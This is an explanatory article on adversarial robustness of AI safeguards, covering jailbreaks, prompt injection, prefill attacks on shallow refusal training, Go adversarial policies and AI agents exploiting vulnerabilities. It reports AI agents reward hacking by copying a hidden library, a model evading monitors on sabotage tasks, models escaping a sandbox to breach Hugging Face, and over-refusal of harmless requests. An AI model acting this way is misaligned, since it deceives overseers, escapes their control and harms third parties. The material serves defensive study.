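# Adversarial robustness of AI safeguards and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities by AI agents

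## Safeguards, attackers and software vulnerabilities

Companies that offer AI models to the public use safeguards, meaning any measures a developer takes to stop an AI system from causing harm. Examples include training the model to decline certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting which accounts can use which abilities, monitoring the model's work, and running programs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what they can reach. All of these safeguards depend on trained models or ordinary software, so they all fail on some inputs, and some people have good reason to look for those inputs. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps working on inputs chosen to make it fail.

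For some years this was mostly a question about what a model would write. It now also involves the older field of software security, because developers offer AI agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. Some of these agents are very good at breaking into software. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its flagship model GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

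### One request and the safeguards it meets

Suppose a freelance developer asks an AI agent to check a bookshop's web server for security flaws and repair any it finds. This is routine work if the bookshop has hired her, but otherwise it is the start of a break-in. The agent cannot tell which from the wording of her request.

Developers apply some safeguards before anyone uses a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, describes how developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. This has limits for requests about server security, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model may also combine harmless knowledge into a dangerous ability, and a user can supply missing information by pasting it into the conversation.

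Developers then train the model to refuse certain requests. They show it examples of good refusals to imitate, and they use reinforcement learning, which trains the model to earn rewards based on ratings from people or other models. The model develops a strong tendency to decline these requests but keeps the underlying ability to fulfill them. The Forum notes that further training on harmful examples, sometimes just dozens of them, can undo this tendency. Developers can also make the model too quick to refuse, so that it turns away legitimate users as well as malicious ones.

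A model's answer can also depend on who sends the request, because developers can verify who their users are and give different groups different abilities. For Astra, OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that it rates as higher risk, and it planned to open the most advanced security work first to a small group of testers.

Filters are another kind of safeguard. A classifier is a model that labels text as allowed or not allowed, and it can examine the request, the answer, or both. A probe is a much smaller classifier that examines the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, instead of the text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that uses the two in sequence. A probe that needs little compute screens every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a second stage, which uses more compute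 and considers the question and answer together. Because a flag from the probe leads only to this second check, the probe can wrongly flag many harmless requests (false positives) without annoying users.

If the request passes, the agent starts work, and the next safeguards limit what it may do rather than what it may write. The developer can require a person's approval before the agent runs code, restrict which files and databases it can open, and limit how long it works alone. A sandbox can cut the agent off from most of the network. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these limits still reduce the damage when other safeguards have failed.

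In OpenAI's set-up for Astra, classifiers check the model's written reasoning and actions as it works and stop the task if they find unauthorised behaviour. A user of ChatGPT or of Codex, the company's coding agent, may then have to review the action before work continues. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's internal monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Some checks happen only afterwards, when automated systems search stored records for patterns of abuse or human reviewers read flagged conversations. People are better at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers reading their work.

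Developers layer these measures because none is dependable alone. This approach, known in security as defence in depth, is meant to keep a single failure from causing harm. In OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still need to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

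### Reliability and adversarial robustness

An app that names the animal in a photograph is adversarially robust if it still gets the answer right when someone has altered the photograph's pixels to cause an error. This is different from being reliable on ordinary photographs, including blurred and badly lit ones. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) illustrates this with a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda, but labels it a wombat after someone adds noise that a person can barely see. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

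The effect became known in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the small change to an image that would most increase a network's error. They found barely perceptible changes that made the network mislabel the image. More surprisingly, the same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. An attacker might therefore prepare an attack on one network and use it on another.

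A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause was how close to linear these networks are. The arithmetic is easiest to see in a purely linear model, which multiplies each input number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. Shift every input by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, each in the direction that its weight favours, and the score moves by

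$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|.$$

If the weights all have size $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically move the score by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so the chosen shift moves the score nearly 400 times as far as a typical random one, even though it changes no single pixel by more. Real networks are not purely linear, but they also withstand random noise better than adversarial noise, according to experiments by Tabacof and Valle summarised in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016).

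Good results on ordinary inputs are therefore weak evidence about what an attacker can do, a point that can be stated formally in terms of worst cases. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried an early remedy, adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it. In their experiment, this reduced a network's errors on a standard set of handwritten digits. It did not solve the problem, and researchers have since produced many attacks, defences and explanations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines the same weakness in the same broad class of image networks.

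Attackers have more options against language models than against image classifiers. They usually try to keep changes to an image too small to notice, but they can write anything to a chatbot, at any length, and try again after every refusal.

### Where the pressure comes from

The most familiar attacker is a user who wants help that the safeguards block, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to provide that help. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the usual approaches are rewording the request, splitting it into steps, or setting it in a different context. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a wide range of blocked requests. Anyone attempting something complicated needs many answers, and finding a new jailbreak for each question is slow. Anthropic also concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

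In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will act on them against its user. For example, a customer comment on the bookshop's server might contain instructions for any AI agent reading it to send the shop's passwords elsewhere. A filter on the freelancer's request would find nothing suspicious, because her request is harmless. The attack can work because the model receives both her instructions and the comment as text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

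A model can also exploit flaws in its own training tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. If a flaw in the task allows a high score without the intended work, the model may find it in some attempt, and training then makes the model more likely to use it again. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent found a flaw in the set-up, gained access to the hidden original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier language models.

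Calling reward hacking adversarial stretches the word a little, since it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. But it poses much the same problem for people who build safeguards, because a safeguard faces many attempts to get past it and the ones that succeed are what matter. OpenAI wants Astra to have safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions that the model takes with no malicious user present. A safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. Strict account rules, for example, keep out malicious users but don't help when the developer's own staff are running the model in a test.

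### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose the bookshop's server runs a program that lets customers download their invoices, but the programmer forgot to limit which files it will return. A visitor could then download files other than invoices. This oversight is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An administrator account that still has its factory password would also count, even if the code contains no mistakes. Many of the definitions under *vulnerability* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms also cover flaws in procedures and internal controls.

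An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are separate skills, and OpenAI assesses its models on both. Many flaws only crash a program, and turning a crash into control of the machine can take a lot of extra work.

The flaw in the invoice program is a zero-day as long as nobody who could repair the program knows about it, so called because the defenders have had zero days to fix it. NIST's *zero day attack* entry covers unknown flaws in hardware, firmware and software. A zero-day is valuable to an attacker because a defender cannot look it up on a list of known problems.

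If someone reports a software flaw, an authorised organisation gives it a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The number consists of a year and a sequence of at least four digits, as in CVE-2014-12345, a sample from the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*. A public record lists the number with a short description and references. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, the number lets different parties know that they are discussing the same flaw.

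The maker of the invoice program can now issue a patch, a change to the installed software that corrects the problem. NIST calls a patch a "repair job" and warns that it is the immediate solution but not necessarily the best one. A patch protects a server only once someone installs it, so until the bookshop does, its server has a flaw that anyone can read about.

Suppose an attacker arrives in that interval, and one of the files the flaw exposes contains the password to the customer database. Passwords, cryptographic keys and access tokens are all credentials, meaning things a system accepts as proof of identity. With a valid credential, the attacker needs no exploit for the database, and the login looks like any other.

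The invoice program runs under an account with few rights, so an attacker who controls the program does not yet control the machine. To get further, the attacker needs privilege escalation, which MITRE ATT&CK's *Privilege Escalation* (2021), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes as gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network. The operating system may, for example, have a flaw that gives an ordinary account the rights of an administrator, or "root". Serious attacks often combine several weaknesses like this. OpenAI reports that Astra combined multiple vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system to go from an unprivileged account to root, in tests led by experts (the company does not specify whether they were outside or in-house).

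### Safeguards are software too

An agent's sandbox, like the bookshop's server, is software that can have vulnerabilities. So can the operating system it runs on, the programs around it that fetch software packages, store credentials and keep logs, and the computers that run filters and monitors. An agent that can exploit software may therefore be able to defeat a safeguard built from software within its reach. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI's models did this in July 2026, when they used a zero-day in third-party software to get from a sandbox to the open internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

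Refusal training is a partial exception because its effects are stored in the model's weights, which a flaw in the sandbox does not change. But refusal training has the weaknesses already described, and it offers little protection if the model does not treat what it is doing as something to refuse.

OpenAI concluded that defenders should expect models to find new vulnerabilities, escalate their privileges and perhaps attack the controls themselves. It responds by using several controls that do not depend on one another. Their independence matters more than their number, because if a filter, a log and an alarm all run on one machine, an agent that gains root there can switch off all three. In August 2026 OpenAI described new network controls, designed so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself open a path to the internet. It also required stronger isolation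 for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output.

Software security also depends on the robustness of AI safeguards. Refusals and filters keep malicious users from using a model to write exploits, so a jailbreak can lead to an attack on someone's server. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. The software around an agent would then be only as safe as the models that guard it, which are themselves vulnerable to jailbreaks and prompt injection.

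## Why average reliability is not enough

Developers often judge a model by how frequently it succeeds on typical inputs. The argument that a safeguard also needs adversarial robustness has four premises:

1. Every safeguard built from a trained model fails on some inputs.
2. Someone, or some process, searches for those inputs.
3. A search finds them far more often than ordinary use does.
4. A few failures, sometimes only one, can cause serious harm.

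If all four hold, a low average failure rate is weak evidence that a safeguard will work, because the average covers mostly inputs that an attacker has no reason to send. The claim that every trained safeguard fails somewhere is based on experience, not proof. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system with a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Whether the premise about harm holds depends on the safeguard. A spam filter can miss one message a week and still be good, but a sandbox may have failed completely if it lets one agent out.

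### Average loss and worst-case loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Ordinary training aims for a low average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs of inputs and labels drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of ordinary cases. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

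$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here, $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For a photograph, $S$ might contain every change that shifts each pixel by at most a small amount. In the inner "max", the attacker finds the most damaging change for each input. In the outer "min", adversarial training looks for the parameters that do best against such changes.

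A filter's average and worst-case failure rates can be very different. Suppose a filter has to catch ten harmful requests, each with 100 possible wordings, and misses one wording of each. Its average failure rate across all the wordings is 1%, but its worst-case failure rate is 100%, because for every request an attacker can choose the wording that gets through.

If the min-max loss is close to zero, almost no input has a change in $S$ that fools the model. Researchers can rarely compute the inner maximum for a large network, so they estimate it by running the best attack they have. Mądry and colleagues' best networks labelled more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly under their strongest attacks, but only 46% of small colour photographs. Mądry's team thought other attacks of the same general type would do little better, though they could not rule out rarer, worse inputs. Some later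 methods prove a guarantee instead. FAR.AI cites a leading 2022 method that could guarantee the right label for 54.6% of images in a standard collection, against changes too small to see. An ordinary network had reached 62% accuracy ten years earlier, with no attacker.

### Text has no agreed set of changes

For photographs, $S$ is a rough substitute for "looks the same to a person". Text has no good equivalent, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two paragraphs with no words in common can express the same request.

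An attacker also has no reason to stay close to any particular starting text. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about malware, which doesn't need to resemble a harmless program as long as it evades the detector. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had already argued that researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons should describe at least one realistic situation where those rules apply. For a public chatbot, $S$ would have to contain every text that asks for the blocked help, and nobody can list them all.

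The loss is also hard to define. Whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement, whereas a picture of a panda has a correct label. A chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that researchers mostly use other language models to judge the answers, and cites 2024 tests in which these judges were often only slightly better than random guessing. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the move to language models has made these problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

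The min-max objective still describes what a developer wants from a chatbot's safeguards, but nobody can calculate its value, so developers measure the attack success rate of particular attackers instead. A high rate means the safeguard is weak, but the rate may be low only because the attackers were weak.

### Ten thousand attempts

Consider a filter that misses 1 attempt in 10,000, and assume that each attempt has the same chance regardless of the others. The chance that it blocks $n$ attempts in a row is $(1-1/10{,}000)^n$, so the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 attempts is

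$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 1-\frac{1}{e}\approx 63\%.$$

A filter that stops 99.99% of attempts has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 30,000. Better average reliability helps, because a filter that misses only 1 attempt in 100,000 doesn't reach that 10% chance until about 10,000 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. If a filter always gives the same result for the same message, sending a blocked message 10,000 times will fail every time. But attackers usually change what they send, and they can use each failure to choose the next attempt.

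Clues from failed attempts can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. A combination lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, so 10,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of opening it. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs at most 40 tries. A chatbot can give similar clues by answering half of a request, or by refusing one wording firmly and another with hesitation.

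Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, automated this kind of learning by having programs propose attacks, score the results and revise the most promising ones. Against two prompt-injection defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while attacks revised in this way succeeded more than 95% of the time. The revised attacks took much more effort per target, as a determined attacker's would.

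### When the searcher is a training process

Reinforcement learning also makes many attempts and learns from them. Developers who want a model to give answers that people like can't pay someone to rate every answer, so they often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model is imperfect, this training also reinforces bad answers that it overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

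Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using models from the GPT-3 series. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on that model's preferences, optimised answers against a proxy, and tracked how the gold reward changed.

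They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the main model itself. For both, they tracked how far the answers had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gold reward $R$ followed these curves:

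$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and $\beta$ sets how much the proxy's errors worsen them later. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, the gold reward has fallen back to its starting value, while the proxy's scores have kept rising. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

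Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve results, and in this experiment it had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length after the extra words had stopped helping. This can happen without the main model intending to deceive. The curves might not hold for a model that can manipulate the proxy on purpose, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do.

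That work is now four years old, and its gold reward came from a model rather than from people. Later researchers found similar patterns elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from methods that learn directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. A parabola in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

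Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and may do damage. Extra data raises this limit very slowly. If constants are ignored, doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons can support would take a trillion comparisons. The formula fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues also point to earlier work in which combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers more cautiously, reduced the problem.

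### Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple tricks

Models may fail on adversarial inputs because they are not yet good enough, in which case the problem would fade as they improve. The board game Go is a favourable test of this idea because the best programs are far stronger than any human, every game they train on has an opponent trying to win, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass.

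In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than to play well in general. The second program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights.

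Their first attacking program won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning that KataGo did not look ahead. The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules in use. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing prematurely, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. This attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, which the researchers call a cyclic attack. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at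 which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour a move on a good home computer. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacking program plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and used it unaided to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. People had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

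KataGo's developer added cyclic positions to its training, and the original attacker almost stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether that protection would hold against new attackers. They also ran nine rounds of training the defender against the latest attacker, then training an attacker against the improved defender. They built another Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The table gives some of the results.

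| Defence | Attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | New non-cyclic attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 version | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
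| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did some good. The separately trained attacker nearly always lost once the defender examined eight times as many positions. Protecting a program against any fixed attack also took little computation, but in the nine-round defence, finding attacks to train against took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. A human player would find the new variations of the cyclic attack no harder to handle than the original, but programs trained to resist one variation were still vulnerable to the next.

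Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their attackers could also practise freely against an opponent that never changed, whereas a company can limit access to its model and keep updating it. The experiments show that great ability does not guarantee robustness, but ability may still help. FAR.AI notes, for example, that image classifiers are more robust when they are first trained on more general data.

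### Why this matters most for safeguards

Average accuracy is a less useful measure for a safeguard than for a translation app, because a safeguard has to work against people who want it to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of networks that detect intruders or malware, which are of little use if attackers can adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. Malicious users also have an incentive to try new methods, because developers can spot and block familiar ones more easily. The most important inputs may therefore be those least like the ones the developer tested.

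FAR.AI extends the argument to "helpers", the models that developers use to train or check other models, such as reward models. It worries more about flaws in helpers than about flaws in the main model, because a flawed helper can cause the main model to learn bad behaviour. It considers this risk high when the main model trains on a helper's scores, and lower when the main model only imitates examples, because it is then not rewarded for fooling the helper.

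Tools that only inspect a finished model also carry less risk, but repeated use can weaken them. A developer whose expensive new model fails a check will probably adjust the training and try again. If the check misses 10% of flawed models and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five flawed versions passes is about 41%.

Not every component has to be unbreakable. FAR.AI was most enthusiastic about methods that would keep working when some of the models involved were exploitable. It guessed in 2023 that there was a 20% chance of anyone solving adversarial robustness before AI transformed society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. But the safeguards as a whole have to withstand an attacker's search for weaknesses. Two filters that each miss 1 attempt in 10,000 would together miss 1 in 100 million if their errors were unrelated, but an attacker will look for inputs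 that fool both.

### Attackers who give up, and attacks that cost too much

One objection is that most attackers give up early. Many people who try to misuse a chatbot are curious or bored, and a few refusals may stop them. If each successful attempt does little harm, the developer can reasonably focus on reducing the number of successes. Limiting how often someone can try also helps, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it may be practical to defend a system against attackers who can send it only a limited number of queries.

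But a thousand people who each stop after ten tries still make 10,000 attempts between them. Persistent attackers can also share what they find. After the Go researchers published their results, other players used the cyclic attack to beat several leading programs. And a training process continues until the developer stops it, regardless of how many attempts fail.

A better objection is that a safeguard only has to make attacks impractical. Much of ordinary security works this way. FAR.AI points out that most major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would let a remote attacker take full control, but most attackers can't find one. Cryptography works this way too, because breaking a good modern cipher would take more computation than anyone has.

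If each attempt costs one dollar and succeeds 1 time in 10,000, the first success costs $10,000 on average. That would deter someone who wants a single answer, but perhaps not a criminal group that could reuse the method against many targets. Attackers who learn from failed attempts would pay less. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence does not offer the kind of security cryptography does if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it within a day.

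In the Go experiments, the same defence greatly increased the training an attacker needed at one setting but not at another. When the defender examined 256 positions per move, the separately trained attacker won over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original attacker had needed to beat the undefended KataGo. When the defender examined 4,096 positions, the new attacker was still winning only 4% of games after 1,401 GPU-days, and its training had stalled. Tseng and colleagues could only discover this difference by training new attackers against the defence.

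## Training a model to refuse under attack

Language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, a long first stage in which they learn to predict text. This stage does not teach them to decline requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two small models straight from pretraining on 330 harmful instructions. The model from Meta's Llama 2 series gave harmful answers 69% of the time, and the one from Google's Gemma series did so 85% of the time. For versions with refusal training, the rates were 0% and 2% when the models were not under attack.

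Refusal training usually has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to make example replies, including refusals, more probable. The second is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights further using ratings of the model's own replies. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to reinforcement learning, uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.

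Both stages cover only the requests somebody thought to include. A model might refuse a plainly worded request for help breaking into the bookshop's server, then comply when the same request is written in a less common language or as a scene in a novel. It can understand these versions because pretraining covered an enormous range of text, but its tendency to refuse comes from a much smaller set of examples.

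### Refusals a few words deep

A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each choice depends on the text so far. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y_1\mid x)\;\pi(y_2\mid x,y_1)\;\pi(y_3\mid x,y_1,y_2)\cdots$$

Training can make a harmful reply a thousand times less likely by lowering only the probability of its first token, without changing the probability of each later token given those before it. Qi and colleagues found that the safety training of the time did roughly this. The refusal-trained Llama model began its replies to 96% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and it differed from the pretrained version mainly in its first few tokens. Starting a pretrained model's reply with an apology and the words "but I cannot" was almost enough to make the model look safe, reducing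 harmful answers to 2% for Llama and 1% for Gemma.

They think models learned this shortcut because training hardly ever penalised it. People who write example replies don't start with harmful help and then switch to a refusal. Once a model almost always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that would earn a low score.

The weakness matters whenever the model's reply doesn't start in its usual way. Some interfaces let a user write the first words of the reply, and when those words were already harmful, the refusal-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Asking for many replies to the same request can have a similar effect, because one of them may start differently.

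Qi's team trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often helped against common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of safety training with standard direct preference optimisation on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, its measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on average. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the marker that normally opens the model's turn and inserts it partway through a reply. The activations at that marker separate harmful from harmless text much more clearly than those at ordinary words, and the separation grows as the reply gets longer. A model halfway through a harmful answer may therefore still carry a usable signal of harm, even if its refusal training no longer affects the text.

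### The adversarial training loop

Adversarial training makes refusal training respond to attackers. The developer repeats four steps:

1. People or automated attackers look for inputs that get harmful help from the current model.
2. The developer decides what the model should have answered.
3. The model trains on those inputs and answers, mixed with ordinary requests so that it stays useful.
4. The attackers try again against the new model.

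A model can't always tell from a request whether the user means harm. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, which could be for a public display or a bomb. Older training taught models to judge the request and then either answer in full or refuse. With GPT-5, OpenAI began to train on how safe the answer is instead. The newer model withholds the detailed specifications but points the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. OpenAI reports that this approach improved both safety and helpfulness, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses.

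Attacker models did much of the searching for attacks on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of whether the training generalized beyond the known attacks. One used a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them written by an attacker model that had contributed nothing to the training data. The other used attackers that converse with the model and adapt to its replies, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. OpenAI reports improvements on both tests and regards the second as promising evidence because its attackers differed a lot from those used in training. The comparison with older models on the fixed set is less informative, since the attackers had designed those jailbreaks to beat the older models.

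A model may learn to resist the attacks in its training data and little else, as happened with the Go programs that learned to handle one version of the cyclic attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) compare the process to a game of "whack-a-mole", because developers cannot list all possible attacks in advance. The training loop also takes a lot of compute, because the developer must search for attacks before each round of training.

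Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it less useful to legitimate users. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

### Whether larger models are harder to attack

Larger models are better at most things, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they are also more robust to attack. It used two families of models, Pythia (7.6 million to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most of the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam or a film review is positive, because even tiny models can do these well. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the input. The study counted only inputs that a model had handled correctly before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary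 mistakes would not look like poor robustness.

Without safety training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about 50 times smaller. In the one test of refusals, which used Qwen models that already had safety training, larger models were consistently more robust. Howe's team suspects that larger models learn more from each safety example. In their adversarial training experiments, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given robustness but used more computation.

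The researchers also compared what attackers and defenders get for their money. If $D$ is the computation spent on adversarial training and $A$ is the computation an attacker needs for a fixed success rate, their results roughly follow

$$A\propto D^{\,s},\qquad s<1.$$

If the slope were $s=1/2$, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study, so attackers gain when both sides double their compute. Larger models started from a better position, and if that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. But this prediction extrapolates from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and mostly from tasks much simpler than refusing a disguised request.

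### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI trains its models to do this with reinforcement learning, and says the reasoning helps them follow specific policies and resist attempts to get around the rules. A model that first restates the task in a strange request may recognize it as a familiar harmful request in disguise.

Zaremba's team at OpenAI tested whether reasoning for longer makes models more robust to attack, using two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did no adversarial training and gave the models no information about the attacks. They varied only how long the models reasoned and how much effort the attacker put in. Many of the tasks were deliberately artificial. For example, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked stretch of text, while an attacker who controlled that text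 tried to make the model answer 42, or the correct answer plus one. The model's answer showed unambiguously whether the attack had worked.

In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In a few it rose first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. When attackers asked for harmful help, however, they often found a wording for which an answer did not clearly break the rules, and their success rate did not fall with more reasoning. Human raters also struggled to agree on some of these answers. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time to think but cannot repair a vague one. This seriously limits refusal training, since real safety policies leave many cases vague.

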